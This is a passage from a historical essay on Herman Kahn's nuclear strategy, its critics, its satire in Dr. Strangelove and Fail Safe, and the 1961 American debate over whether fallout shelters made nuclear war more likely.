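The comparison to a messenger suits the casualty figures but not the rest of the book, because Kahn also recommended policy. Commentary's *Know-It-All*, a friend's review of a Kahn biography, says he wanted the United States to have a "not incredible first-strike capability" because he believed it would discourage Soviet provocations and blackmail. The Crimson stressed that he wanted this only for bargaining, and the Washington Examiner says he was an early supporter of a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Even so, the pledge would have done little to reassure a Soviet general who learned that the United States was acquiring the means to strike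 first. It was fair to attack Kahn for this proposal, because it was his own advice.

Another complaint was that rational analysis is useless when decision-makers are irrational. Kahn replied that engineers can rationally design a safety system for an insane asylum by taking the inmates' irrationality into account, and that no superintendent would hand the design over to an inmate. But the engineer does not need the inmates to operate the system, whereas Kahn's controlled wars depend on frightened leaders to count the destroyed cities, interpret the enemy's restraint correctly and stop in time. Arms Control Wonk (2009) likewise criticized the whole Cold War literature on escalation for relying on rational choice, which might be scarce once somebody had used a nuclear weapon.

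Another objector had asked him to imagine a parent in a burning building who can save only one of two children. The objector argued that the parent would decide on the spur of the moment, so agonising beforehand would do no good, and doing it in front of the children would be especially cruel. Kahn answered that what a country can do in a nuclear crisis depends on what it has prepared. A family that thinks about fires in advance may buy a ladder. In defending publication, he also came close to saying that citizens are not children. He thought the public should be informed because it ultimately decides policy, directly or indirectly, and he expected outsiders to have ideas that officials lacked. He also warned that if people called every detached discussion immoral, specialists would retreat into secrecy, while everyone else would grow more innocent and be more shocked when they finally overheard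 them.

Kahn disliked the suggestion that he should write with more reverence. "One does not do research in a cathedral", he wrote, and if everyday language jarred on the reader, he thought that was all the more reason to use it. He was tempted to ask critics of the "icy rationality" of places like RAND whether they would "prefer a warm, human error".

The question rests on the assumption that cold analysts make fewer errors. They may make fewer of certain kinds, such as refusing to count the dead because the count is upsetting. But Kahn's team was calm when it left out the combined effects of an attack, an omission Kahn calmly described to Congress. Ghamari-Tabrizi concludes that playing down the scientific uncertainties was folly, and that brushing aside the morality of fighting such a war was worse than folly. Edmund Levin, who reviewed her book for the Washington Examiner, finds this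 unfair because Kahn repeatedly pointed out the gaps in his own work. Levin is right about the uncertainties, but he and Ghamari-Tabrizi disagree about morality more than they need to, because Kahn had moral views and deliberately left most of them out of his book.

By the 1980s, according to Rising Powers Initiative's *Kahn, Herman*, he was arguing more explicitly that a government that relies on deterrence without any plan for its failure is immoral as well as irresponsible. This reverses Newman's accusation, because it implies that the people who refuse to think past the first explosion are the ones being careless with lives.

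### The surgeon and the patient

Kahn's best-known comparison was with surgery. Nobody shows a surgeon pictures of the patient's wife and children during an operation, he wrote, or expects a surgical textbook to carry captions like "A particularly deplorable tumor". A surgeon needs to know that a certain cut hurts, but it would be morbid to dwell on it. In his letter to Miller, Kahn similarly asked whether readers of a treatise on cancer become indifferent to pain because its author does not keep saying that the aim is to save lives.

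This works as a reply to people who judged Kahn by his tone. Medical writing about death is normally flat, and we don't infer from it that pathologists are cruel. Kahn also used it against the suspicion that a man who studies war must like war. He said that even a repressed sadist may make a good surgeon, so the motive is irrelevant to the value of the work.

The problem with the comparison to surgery is that a patient has usually agreed to the operation and stands to benefit from it. The Russians and people in neutral countries had not agreed to anything, and Americans had agreed only in the sense that they voted. Kahn has a good reply, which is that publishing the risks is the nearest a government can come to informed consent, and the critics who wanted secrecy would have taken even that away. But he was publishing in one country about a war that would affect several.

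Unlike a surgeon, who doesn't cause the tumour, a strategist also helps to shape the threat he studies. If Kahn persuaded Washington to build shelters and missiles that could survive an attack, Moscow would see them and respond, and the United States would then face a more dangerous enemy. Kahn, who had written about the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, understood this as well as anyone. A strategist therefore has to justify his recommendations by their effect on both governments.

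Another question is when the analyst's detachment ends. Kahn admitted that the ideal analyst would have a "disciplined empathy", but that in practice the mind recoils from staying conscious of the tragedy at every moment while probing these problems. That excuses an analyst at his desk, but the disarmament activist H. Stuart Hughes was thinking about the moment of decision. *How to Think the Unthinkable* (Wilson 2005) cites a passage from the end of Ghamari-Tabrizi's book in which Hughes says that the best anyone can do is to choose "in the agony of conscience", convinced that the choice will be in some sense wrong. Wilson imagines Kahn making the same wager, probably laughing, and then going for a swim.

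Hughes and Kahn could both be right, provided that whoever takes over from the analyst still feels the agony. A surgeon talks to the family after the operation, but a strategist has no similar duty in the working day.

### Rapoport, Green and Cohn

Three scholars shifted the argument from Kahn's personality to the kind of thinking he represented. Anatol Rapoport was the hardest for strategists to dismiss, because he was a game theorist himself. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) he argued that strategic thinking and conscience start from different questions. A strategist takes two opponents and their aims as given and looks for the move that serves one of them best. He has already skipped the questions of conscience, such as whether any aim justifies the harm and whether the two sides have to be enemies at all. Rapoport did not think adding moral harms to the calculation would fix this,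 since an act may violate conscience whatever the result of the calculation.

In his letter to Miller, Kahn took the conciliatory view that technical and humane language are both necessary and neither is sufficient. If Rapoport is right, this is too simple, because the technical part comes first and determines which questions are left for the humane part. A defender of Kahn can reply that a president with a troubled conscience still has missiles and an adversary, and still has to decide whether to build shelters. Refusing to compare the possible wars can also lead to deaths. Rapoport shows that the strategist's calculation is incomplete, but not that the president would do better without it.

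In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green challenged the strategists' authority, arguing that deterrence theorists presented political and moral choices as scientific findings. Nobody had data on whether the Soviet Union would attack if it thought it could win, or on how much risk of annihilation a free country ought to accept. Analysts assumed answers, and those assumptions largely determined their results. A citizen who rejected the assumptions then seemed not to understand the science. On this account, the callousness lies in the method, which lets an analyst make a decision about millions of lives without noticing.

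Kahn is less exposed to this criticism than many of his colleagues, because he had admitted that the sums in his civil defence programme rested on intuition. He had also complained in 1962 that critics seldom attacked the analysts' methods and competence, as Green did. But Kahn did what Green objected to when he wrote of laymen growing "innocent, or naive" and therefore outraged by professional discussion, even though some of those laymen understood the discussion and disagreed with it.

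Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar, instead drew her evidence from her own experience. She attended a summer workshop on nuclear strategy in 1984 and then spent a year among defence intellectuals at a university centre. Her article "Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals" (1987) describes learning their language. She had expected to find it repellent but found it fun. The terms were quick and clever, and using them made her feel in control of something that had terrified her.

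As she became better at the experts' language, she found it harder to express the concerns that had brought her there. When she asked a question in ordinary English, the men around her treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, so she used their technical vocabulary, which had no word for peace. The nearest term was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance between weapons. The experts talked about what would happen to missiles, bombers and command posts, and she could follow a whole discussion of a nuclear exchange in which human beings appeared only as "collateral damage".

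Of the three, Cohn comes closest to supporting the charge of callousness, because she describes a change in a particular person and how it happened. But this is one observer's experience, and her conscience plainly survived, since she wrote the article afterwards. Her account also does not establish that the jargon led any official to make a worse decision. Psychologists have since tested more directly whether large numbers of victims dull people's feelings.

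A defender could add that the complaint about euphemism doesn't fit Kahn well. He used words any newspaper reader would understand to write about cancer, vomiting and survivors burying their dead, and this plainness upset people. Cohn's discovery that the language was fun fits him better. A critic of the time, quoted in The American Conservative, felt "a certain magnetism" in the way Kahn revelled in awfulness. An officer who laughs at the assistant shooting General LeMay has grasped something true about deterrence, but he is probably not thinking about anybody in Leningrad as he laughs.

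## Dr. Strangelove and the satire of nuclear strategists

Stanley Kubrick, an American film director working in England, satirized strategists like Kahn in *Dr. Strangelove or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*, which opened in January 1964. The film made a much larger audience laugh than Kahn had at his briefings for officers, and some of its best lines are close to his own.

In the film, General Jack D. Ripper believes Communists are poisoning Americans through fluoridated water, and he sends his B-52 bombers to attack the Soviet Union. President Muffley tries to recall them, then learns from the Soviet ambassador that a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil will set off a Doomsday Machine and kill everyone. One damaged bomber gets through. As the world ends, Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser and an ex-Nazi in a wheelchair, works out how a few people might survive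 underground.

### From thriller to comedy

Kubrick had planned a serious film about nuclear war. Maland (1979), in *Dr. Strangelove (1964)*, quotes him as saying in 1963 that he had been reading about the subject for some four years and owned 70 or 80 technical books on it. He talked to Kahn and to Thomas Schelling, another leading strategist. He also bought the rights to *Red Alert*, a 1958 thriller by Peter George, a former Royal Air Force officer, in which a deranged American general orders an attack and the world narrowly escapes. Schelling admired the novel so much that he gave away about four dozen copies, according to Lindley (2009), in *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie*.

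Kubrick, Schelling and George spent an afternoon trying to update the plot by starting the war with missiles, which had become more important since George wrote the book. They failed because missiles would have ended the war before the president could argue with his advisers, and only bombers left time for those scenes. That is a good reason for a dramatist to choose bombers, but a planner can't assume that a war will leave time for discussion.

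While drafting the script, Kubrick kept throwing out ideas because people would laugh at them. After a month he decided these were the most truthful ideas he had. In December 1962 he called the novelist Terry Southern, who describes the conversation in Criterion's *Notes from the War Room* (1994). Kubrick told him that nuclear war was too fantastic for any conventional treatment and that he could now see it only as "some kind of hideous joke". A studio executive later asked Southern to tell Kubrick that New York saw nothing funny about the end of the world.

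### The Bland Corporation's study

When Muffley asks how a Doomsday Machine could work, Strangelove says he once commissioned a study of it from the "Bland Corporation". He concluded that the machine was feasible but no use as a deterrent, because an accidental attack would set it off. Maland traces these details to *On Thermonuclear War*, where Kahn presented the machine as an example of what not to build. Kubrick therefore kept even Kahn's verdict, but viewers can easily miss it because Strangelove goes on to explain with obvious pleasure how convincing such a threat would be.

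Boyer (2004) points out in *"Dr. Strangelove" at 40* that George's novel, published two years before Kahn's book, already gave the Soviet Union a pre-programmed system of massive retaliation. The Washington Examiner, however, credits Kahn's book with the whole idea of the doomsday machine. Kubrick probably took the plot from George and the think-tank study from Kahn.

The film's machine is also more dangerous than the one Kahn described. In the passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagined an American device costing about $10 billion, which a computer would trigger if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kubrick's machine is Soviet and still secret, and a single explosion sets it off. With Kahn's threshold, one stray bomber carrying two bombs would not have ended the world. Kahn rejected the machine even with that threshold and with human leaders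 in control of it, so the change doesn't misrepresent his conclusion.

Kahn wrote that he used to be wary of mentioning the doomsday machine in case some colonel drew up an official requirement for one. Almost everyone he asked was against the idea, but a few scientists and engineers told him it was a great one, which he found "disquieting". In the film, General Turgidson, a senior Air Force officer, hears about the Soviet machine and wishes his own side had one.

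The ambassador says his government built its machine because it feared a "doomsday gap". Kahn had already made a similar joke. He imagined each side rushing to publish a list of acts that would trigger its machine, with the first paragraph of each list forbidding the other side to build a machine of its own.

### Two casualty figures and a mine shaft

Turgidson wants to follow Ripper's bombers with an all-out attack on Soviet airfields and missile bases. He tells President Muffley to choose between "two admittedly regrettable, but nevertheless, distinguishable post-war environments", one with 20 million people killed and the other with 150 million. The phrase is the heading of Kahn's casualty table with a few words changed. When Muffley calls the proposal mass murder, Turgidson concedes that the country would get its "hair mussed".

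Turgidson's subtraction is correct, but like Kahn's table it leaves out the dead on the other side. Kahn used the comparison mainly to argue for measures that would save lives if war came, whereas Kubrick has Turgidson use it to argue for a surprise attack. The change is only somewhat unfair to Kahn, because he also wanted the United States to have a credible capacity to strike first.

Turgidson is less exaggerated as a portrait of an Air Force general. Boyer reports that in 1957 General Curtis LeMay told a government commission that if a Soviet attack ever looked likely, he would destroy the bombers before they took off. When someone reminded him that this was not national policy, LeMay said it was his policy.

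Strangelove's plan for survivors also draws on Kahn, who, according to The American Conservative, suggested encouraging mining under cities to give people shafts to shelter in. The film keeps the mines and the confidence that an orderly society could shelter in them and later return to the surface. But Kahn wanted room for ordinary city dwellers, while Strangelove wants to save the country's political and military leaders, with ten women to every man, for about a hundred years. Turgidson immediately worries about a "mineshaft gap".

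Strangelove's breeding programme and Nazi salutes have nothing to do with Kahn, who came from New Jersey. Greiner (2014), in *»Simple to Understand«?*, argues that these details softened the satire for American audiences, who could treat the mad strategist as foreign even though the film's ideas came from a research institute in California.

### Critics, audiences and Kahn

Several reviewers were offended. Bosley Crowther of The New York Times found much of the film brilliant and much of it "grave and dangerous", in a review quoted by TCM's *The Critics' Corner on Dr. Strangelove*. He was troubled by its contempt for the whole defence establishment, including the president. The Washington Post said that no Communist could dream of a more effective anti-American film to show abroad. The Los Angeles Times critic sat through two screenings and said he would sooner drink hemlock. The paper reprinted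 some of his review for the film's fiftieth anniversary (Los Angeles Times, 2014).

Film Sufi's *Dr. Strangelove* (2011) quotes a letter by the writer Lewis Mumford defending the film. He thought the sick thing was a supposedly moral and democratic country adopting such a policy without open public debate. Kahn would have agreed that public debate was needed, which was one of his reasons for publishing.

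Robert Brustein, in The New York Review of Books, thought *Dr. Strangelove* might be the most courageous film ever made. He predicted that conservatives would call it subversive and liberals would call it irresponsible, and he cheerfully agreed with both. Robert Hatch, in The Nation, worried that people who already agreed with Kubrick would cheer and everyone else would resent him.

The resentment was milder than expected. Susan Sontag recalled in *Theater, Etc* (1964) that liberal intellectuals at the previews had feared mobs of American Legion members would storm the cinemas. Nobody picketed, and the film broke box-office records. Perhaps Kubrick had persuaded more people than Hatch thought possible, but many viewers may have enjoyed a very funny film without taking it as an argument about policy.

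Kahn liked *Dr. Strangelove*. According to the Washington Examiner, he asked Kubrick after a special screening whether the borrowed material entitled him to a royalty. Kubrick missed the joke and told him sternly that "it doesn't work that way". Kahn's biographer Ghamari-Tabrizi thinks Kubrick copied Kahn's style more than he satirised it, and that both men believed sick humour loosened people's inhibitions.

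If she is right, Kahn's jokes can't have been what made him seem callous, because Mumford praised Kubrick for much the same kind of humour. The difference is that Kahn went on from his jokes to recommend shelters and missiles, while Kubrick ended his film with mushroom clouds and a sentimental song.

### Fail Safe, the serious version

In October 1964, Columbia Pictures released another film about accidental nuclear war, Sidney Lumet's *Fail Safe*, which is close to the film Kubrick had first meant to make. It is based on a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler that resembled *Red Alert* so closely that both George and Kubrick took legal action, according to *Stanley Kubrick, Dr. Strangelove*. In Lumet's film, a technical fault sends American bombers to Moscow. The president cannot stop the last of them, so he orders the destruction of New York to convince the Soviet leaders that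 the attack was an accident. The film also has a Kahn figure, Professor Groeteschele, who talks easily about striking first. Boyer says the film never caught the public imagination as Kubrick's did.

The philosopher Sidney Hook wrote a serious rebuttal of the novel, with more than eighty pages of technical argument against its premise. Brustein found this an embarrassing amount of effort to devote to a shoddy bestseller. Meyer (1964), of the conservative magazine National Review, replied that the book was a political tract disguised as melodrama and that Hook was right to expose it.

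Meyer had a point, because if a novel persuades its readers that an accidental war is likely, somebody ought to check its claims about codes, radios and procedures. Brustein tried to exempt *Dr. Strangelove* from such checking by calling it a sick joke, based less on verifiable facts than on "unconscious terrors". That defense protects the film from Hook's criticism, but it also means that nobody can cite the film as evidence that such a war could happen.

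### What satire can establish

Crowther had complained that he wanted to know what the film proved. The Quincy Institute's *On Missing Dr. Strangelove* (2023) calls this an odd thing to ask of a film, because Kubrick meant it to be subversive and unsettling. But people treat the film as evidence. Lindley quotes a defence analyst who told him that you can learn everything about nuclear strategy from it, and Lindley considers this only a mild overstatement.

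The film does show how detached Kahn's language is from the deaths it describes. Kubrick took a phrase from a table, changed a few words, and gave it to Turgidson, who is asking the president for permission to start a war. A reader can pass over "distinguishable" in a heading, but the word is hard to ignore when Turgidson applies it to 20 million dead. Kahn's defence that surgeons also talk flatly about death doesn't help much here, because the president has not yet agreed to the war and Turgidson is trying to persuade him.

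The journalist Fred Kaplan, quoted in Wang's *Herman Kahn and the Bomb*, says that Kahn wanted a vocabulary for discussing nuclear strategy "comfortably and easily". Kubrick made a good case that this comfort was part of the problem.

But satire can't show that a calculation is wrong. Turgidson says that a surprise attack would destroy 90 percent of the Soviet Union's nuclear forces and that at most 20 million Americans would die. Nothing in the film tests those figures, and he would be just as funny if they were right. The screenwriters make them irrelevant by adding the Doomsday Machine. McNamara's 1962 estimate of how many Soviet missiles would survive a first strike was a proper refutation, and it would count against a clever and humane general just as much as against Turgidson.

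The same limit applies to the film's accident. The Air Force insisted that a regional commander could not order a nuclear attack, and Kubrick included a disclaimer saying so. Boyer reports Kaplan's view that such an order was possible under Chrome Dome, a bomber procedure in force from 1961 to 1968. The film may have been more accurate than its disclaimer, but an audience in 1964 had no way to tell.

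Greiner thinks the comedy misled people about where the danger lay. He argues that deterrence was unstable enough without any lunatics, and that politicians worried about their credibility took greater risks than generals eager for war. He mentions that Kennedy had Moscow sounded out in 1963 about a nuclear strike to disarm China. According to Schelling, Kubrick wanted to avoid insulting the Air Force but couldn't find a way to start the film's war without a psychopathic officer.

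This is a good criticism of the characters but a weaker one of the plot, because sane people had sensible reasons for designing the system that Ripper abuses. It lets lower commanders retaliate if an attack destroys Washington, so that the Soviet Union gains nothing by attacking the capital first. The bombers' radios also shut out false messages from the enemy. Lindley points out that each precaution makes sense separately, but together they make Ripper's order nearly impossible to reverse. Kahn's team had made a similar mistake by studying the effects of an attack one at a time.

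### Policy and reputation

There is little sign that the film changed policy. The studio's publicity material, Columbia Pictures' *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), mentions the hot line between Washington and Moscow and the ban on most nuclear tests as already in place, so neither resulted from the film. Hatch thought that the strategists' standing had fallen badly before the film came out. Chrome Dome continued for four years after the film and ended after a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland. Forty years after the film, Boyer found that think tanks were still influential in nuclear policy. Maland places the film at the start of a dissent that spread through American society in the late 1960s, but the Vietnam War probably did more to spread it.

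The effect on Kahn's reputation is much easier to see. In May 1965 The Spectator's *Tailpiece* (1965) said that film fans knew Kahn as the supposed model for both Strangelove and Groeteschele, and that the real man was large, fat and quick to laugh. Two months later a critic in The New York Review of Books opened a review of Kahn's latest book by saying that Kahn "is Dr. Strangelove". The review also linked him to the word "megadeaths", which appears on a folder in the film's War Room. The critic called the Doomsday Machine "that Strangelove monstrosity", although Kahn had published the idea more than three years before the film.

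Writers still disagree about how much of Kahn is in the character. Maland sees a mixture of Kahn, the physicist Edward Teller and Henry Kissinger, then known for his writing on nuclear strategy. The Linda Hall Library says Kahn was "patently" not the model. Kahn said Kubrick had told him the character wasn't supposed to be him.

Confusing Kahn with Strangelove made Kahn's critics lazier. Anyone who called him Strangelove could skip finding out what his calculations left out, even though he had told Congress about those omissions in 1959.

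The film's images also stuck with people in power. Greiner repeats a story, which may not be true, that Ronald Reagan asked to see the War Room when he became president and had trouble believing it didn't exist, because he had seen it in the film.

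## Fallout shelters and the fear that preparing for war invites it

In the summer of 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened to end the Western powers' rights in Berlin. President John F. Kennedy responded on 25 July in a televised speech, *Report on the Berlin Crisis* (1961), asking Congress for almost $3.5 billion more for defence. The request included $207 million for civil defence, mainly to find, mark and stock fallout shelters in existing buildings. Kennedy said he hoped to tell every citizen what they could do "without delay" to protect their families.

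President Kennedy had already proposed a national shelter programme in May 1961, and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought he had explained it coolly and clearly at the time as a long-range policy. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter* (1961), Lippmann blamed Kennedy's July speech for making shelters sound like an emergency measure against a six-month ultimatum. Many people took it that way. American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961* (1980) reports that civil defence officials gave out 22 million copies of a shelter manual, while hundreds of contractors offered to install shelters in back gardens.

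### Ninety-seven out of a hundred

Life magazine's cover that September promised that 97 out of 100 Americans could survive a nuclear war if they followed the advice inside (described on a bookseller's blog, Ptak 2011). Life had more than 28 million adult readers, and the issue included an introductory letter from Kennedy, reprinted in *How You Can Survive Fallout* (1961). Losing 3 people in 100 would have meant about 5 million deaths. A month later, Time's *Civil Defense* gave much higher estimates for an attack on 150 cities: 160 million dead if the country had no shelters, 85 million if it had fallout shelters, and 25 million if it also had blast shelters.

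Much depended on the attack that each estimate assumed. The chemist Willard Libby, a Nobel laureate, wrote that 90 to 95 percent of Americans could survive with proper protection. Eight physicists at the University of Iowa replied that he had considered one particular kind of attack, and by no means the most probable. (Libby had built himself a shelter for $30, and a brush fire later destroyed part of it.)

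Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, pointed out that an enemy could explode its bombs high in the air, producing little fallout but enormous fires. People could then suffocate in their fallout shelters. He calculated that a 50-megaton bomb would have a blast radius of about 13 miles and an incendiary radius of 50 miles. Schwartz (1961), in *The Illusion of Civil Defence*, reviewed Piel's article for Harvard's student newspaper and objected that Piel never asked whether shelters would work in the kind of attack the government's experts expected. They expected an attack on bomber bases and missile sites, with most people well away from the explosions.

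A hardware dealer in Austin, Texas, told reporters that he had put four rifles in his shelter to keep the neighbours out. A Jesuit priest said such violence was legitimate self-defence, while the Episcopal bishop of Washington called it "utterly immoral". American Heritage gives the clergy much of the credit for ending the shelter craze. By late November, 19 of the 3.5 million people in Cook County, Illinois, had applied for a permit to build a home shelter.

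### How shelters might bring war nearer

The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Denounce Plans for Shelters* (1961) reported that groups of professors across the country thought shelters gave "a false sense of security" and so made war more likely. Shelters could be both useless and dangerous, because a president who wrongly believes his people are safe may take the same risks as one whose people are. A useless shelter that everybody trusts would be the worst kind, since it could raise the chance of war without saving anyone.

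At Princeton, 100 faculty members signed a letter against the programme and 120 signed one in favour. The opponents, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Shelters Cause Split In Princeton Faculty*, wrote that Americans might be "more willing to go to the brink" if they believed they could survive a war. Advocates of civil defence expected a similar effect and welcomed it. Kahn's team at RAND, for example, had listed greater freedom of action in foreign policy among the benefits of protecting civilians.

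The Federation of American Scientists agreed that shelters would probably make American leaders more willing to fight under extreme provocation, but only slightly, because no foreseeable programme would lead them to take nuclear war lightly. It added that Soviet leaders would know about the change and would presumably be more careful about provoking the United States, for instance over Berlin.

The Soviet leaders might instead read the shelters as preparation for a first strike. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide who worked on the shelter programme, said in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Kennedy had told him to find something sensible that "didn't in itself increase the probability of war". This counted against blast shelters, because a government planning to attack would send its people into them as it launched its missiles. Blast shelters would also have cost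 $50 billion to $100 billion. Kaysen and his colleagues recommended modest fallout shelters, which the Federation thought too weak to alarm anyone. But on Time's figures blast shelters would have saved another 60 million lives, so a programme that protected people better would also look more like part of a plan to attack.

A Soviet general would have had some reason for suspicion. That summer Kaysen and Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official, sketched a limited first strike against Soviet missiles and bombers. Kaysen insisted that they only wanted to see what such a plan would look like, though he granted that there was "something in" the argument that making a plan is the first step towards using it. He replied that the existing war plan was to hit the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China with practically everything, and that having no smaller plan might make the big one more likely to be used.

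Waskow (1961), a former congressional assistant, predicted in the pamphlet *Civil defense* that the Soviets would also respond to shelters by building bigger bombs. He argued that enlarging a weapon from 10 or 20 megatons to 50 or 100 was easier than improving everybody's shelter, so each improvement in shelters would provoke a larger attack and more people would die.

Shelters could also accustom the public to the idea of war. Otto Klineberg, a professor at Columbia, argued in a pamphlet described in Realtime1960s' *Specialists Cast Doubt on National Shelter Program* that shelters "reduce our will to find a peaceful solution". The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1962) had a similar worry about officials, and doubted that many of them could keep regarding civil defence coolly as a show to impress the Russians. The Federation also considered the opposite possibility, that a public that faced the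 danger realistically might support drastic political action to prevent war.

### Blackmail and accidents

Supporters of shelters answered that an unprotected country invites threats. If the Soviet Union could kill most Americans and lose far fewer of its own people, it could demand concessions in Berlin or elsewhere, and an American president might have to give in. Kennedy gave this argument little support in his May message, which the House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* (1961) discusses. He said that civil defence would not be needed to deter an attack if the United States could retaliate strongly enough, and that it could not replace that ability. He wanted shelters as insurance against "an irrational attack, a miscalculation, an accidental war".

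The committee thought that civil defence helped to deter an attack. It also reported Kahn's testimony on the opposite fear, that civil defence could become what Merton called a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Americans afraid of a Russian attack start a civil defence programme, the Russians take fright and respond with countermeasures, and war could result. The committee could not rule this out but thought a "self-defeating prophecy" more credible, because strength was more likely to keep the peace than to start a war. It added that the Russians also had an active civil defence programme. This is a fair point against calling shelters aggressive in themselves, but the committee did not apply its reasoning about deterrence consistently. Shelters that could influence Soviet decisions enough to help deter an attack might also make one more likely.

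The argument about accidents is more convincing. The Federation imagined officers receiving unclear evidence that Soviet missiles were on the way. They would want to strike at once, to destroy as many Soviet weapons as possible before they could be used against Americans. If most Americans were in shelters, fewer would die while the officers waited to make sure. But the Federation thought that protecting the missiles and bombers would do much more to prevent an accidental war, so this argument supports studying the danger of accidental war more than it supports building shelters.

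### A break-even calculation

Suppose that war has a 1 percent chance of breaking out in any year and would kill 100 million people. The expected toll is then 1 million deaths a year. If shelters cut the toll of a war to 40 million without changing its likelihood, expected deaths fall to 400,000 a year. If shelters also make war more likely, they still save lives on average as long as the yearly chance stays below 2.5 percent, but above that, expected deaths exceed the original 1 million.

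These numbers are invented, but the method works for any others. The break-even chance of war is the original chance multiplied by the deaths without shelters and divided by the deaths with them. Kahn told the House committee that 20 million dead is better than 40 million. On those figures, shelters would be worth having unless they doubled the chance of war. Time estimated that fallout shelters would reduce deaths from 160 million to 85 million, so they would have to make war almost 1.9 times as likely to cancel the benefit.

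Even a doubling of the chance of war could go undetected, though it may seem too large an effect for marked basements to have. If the original chance is only 0.1 percent a year, doubling it means one extra war in a thousand years. The calculation also leaves out deaths abroad. If the war in the invented example would also kill 100 million people in the Soviet Union, whom American shelters don't protect, the total falls only from 200 million to 140 million. The break-even chance is then about 1.4 percent instead of 2.5.

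In a book published after his death, excerpted as *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* (1984), Kahn wrote that a minor weakening of deterrence would be justified if it enormously reduced the damage from a war. His critics could agree with that principle, but they disagreed with him about how much shelters would raise the chance of war, which neither side had measured.

### The missile gap

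Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the "missile gap", the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed otherwise, and Kaysen said the administration discovered that the United States was ahead. According to The American Prospect, a 1961 intelligence estimate found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place, when the United States had 185.

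The build-up went ahead anyway. Defense Secretary McNamara proposed 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles and 36 submarines carrying 16 missiles each. Kaysen and the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, calculated that 500 or 600 land-based missiles and perhaps half to two-thirds of the submarines would be enough. Kennedy sided with McNamara. Kaysen explained that Kennedy had to take account of what he and other Democrats had said in the campaign, and of the Air Force, which rejected the new intelligence and wanted perhaps as many as 10,000 missiles.

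The mistaken estimate of a Soviet missile lead helped to produce real weapons even after the people in charge knew it was wrong. Warnings of a race to build AI raise the same worry. Belief in a Soviet lead made the American lead larger, so the estimate was not quite a self-fulfilling prophecy, at least at first. The Soviet Union built a large missile force later in the 1960s, but it might have done so anyway.

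Kahn wrote in his 1984 book that the United States and the Soviet Union had developed almost all their strategic weapons with "remarkably little account" of what the other was building, partly because a new system could take 10 to 15 years to enter service. If he was right, Waskow's prediction that shelters would lead to bigger bombs is less likely to be correct. But Kahn's claim doesn't fit the missile gap well, since fear of Soviet missiles was one of the reasons the United States ordered so many of its own.

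### Evacuation plans and the protests of the 1980s

Interest in shelters faded with the Berlin crisis. Early in 1962 Kennedy asked for $700 million for the following year's civil defence, but Congress was sceptical and the programme, in Kaysen's words, "really didn't amount to much". Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Pushes Fallout Shelters* reports that Kennedy complained that July that nobody is interested when the skies are clear, but when the clouds come everyone asks why the government hasn't done more.

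The argument returned under President Ronald Reagan. T. K. Jones, a Pentagon official, told the journalist Robert Scheer that Americans could survive a nuclear war by digging holes, covering them with doors and heaping earth on top, provided there were enough shovels. The Federal Emergency Management Agency was planning "crisis relocation", which meant moving people from likely targets to the countryside in the days before an attack. Some cities and counties refused to take part.

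Evacuation is harder to defend than shelters against the charge of provoking an attack. A basement stocked with food looks the same in a crisis as in a quiet year, but an enemy can see a city emptying and may conclude that the other side is about to attack. Waskow had argued in 1961 that streams of refugees would invite the Soviet Union to strike at once, while people were on the roads and least protected.

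Kahn suggested in 1984 that measures to limit the damage of a nuclear war might cut deaths from 50–100 million to 10–40 million without making war materially more likely. But this reduction depended on missile defences and attacks against Soviet weapons as well as civil defence. The first two would give the Soviet Union much better reasons to fear a first strike than civil defence would.

### What the history can tell us

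The fear that the public would get used to nuclear war has the least evidence behind it. Kennedy's speech made people anxious rather than complacent. Kaysen recalled that the reaction dampened Kennedy's enthusiasm, and that Kennedy had meant to sign a civil defence pamphlet himself but decided to let McNamara send it out. In the 1980s, talk of surviving a nuclear war helped draw large crowds to protests for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Kahn opposed the freeze but conceded that the campaign had been an effective way to tell Western leaders they had to address public fears.

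The evidence about the Soviet reaction is thinner. Time's *Civil Defense Coffins or Shields* quotes the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, as calling shelters "coffins and tombs prepared in advance" in early 1962. If he meant it, he had little reason to fear that shelters would make Americans feel safe enough to attack. But he might have said this to discourage them from building shelters that did worry him. Since the United States never built the large programme that critics feared most, nobody found out how Moscow would have responded to one.

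Kennedy's advisers drafted a plan for a limited first strike, but he did not order it. Kaysen says Kennedy's instinct over Berlin was to look for the smallest effective response. This is some evidence against the idea that planning a war leads to fighting it, but it concerns only one president, who also knew that Americans had almost no shelters.

The absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence about whether shelters made war more likely. If the chance of war was 1 percent a year, the chance of forty years without one was about 67 percent. If shelters and talk of survival had raised the yearly chance to 2.5 percent, the break-even figure in the invented example, the chance of forty years without war would still have been about 36 percent. Forty peaceful years therefore favour the lower figure by less than two to one. Kahn, who had good reason to credit preparation, wrote of the years before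 the mid-1960s that "we were fortunate" no accidental war had occurred.

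## The War Game, The Day After and a secret war game

Kahn's critics accused him of describing nuclear war too coolly. Two television films, Britain's *The War Game* and America's *The Day After*, were instead criticized as too upsetting. Much of the opposition to them came from officials and supporters of nuclear deterrence.

Late in 1964 Peter Watkins, a young BBC director, proposed a film about what a Soviet nuclear strike might do to a small part of Kent, in south-east England. In a statement reprinted in Television Heaven's *The War Game*, he said that British television was reluctant to discuss the arms race and that most people had "absolutely no information" about the effects of nuclear weapons.

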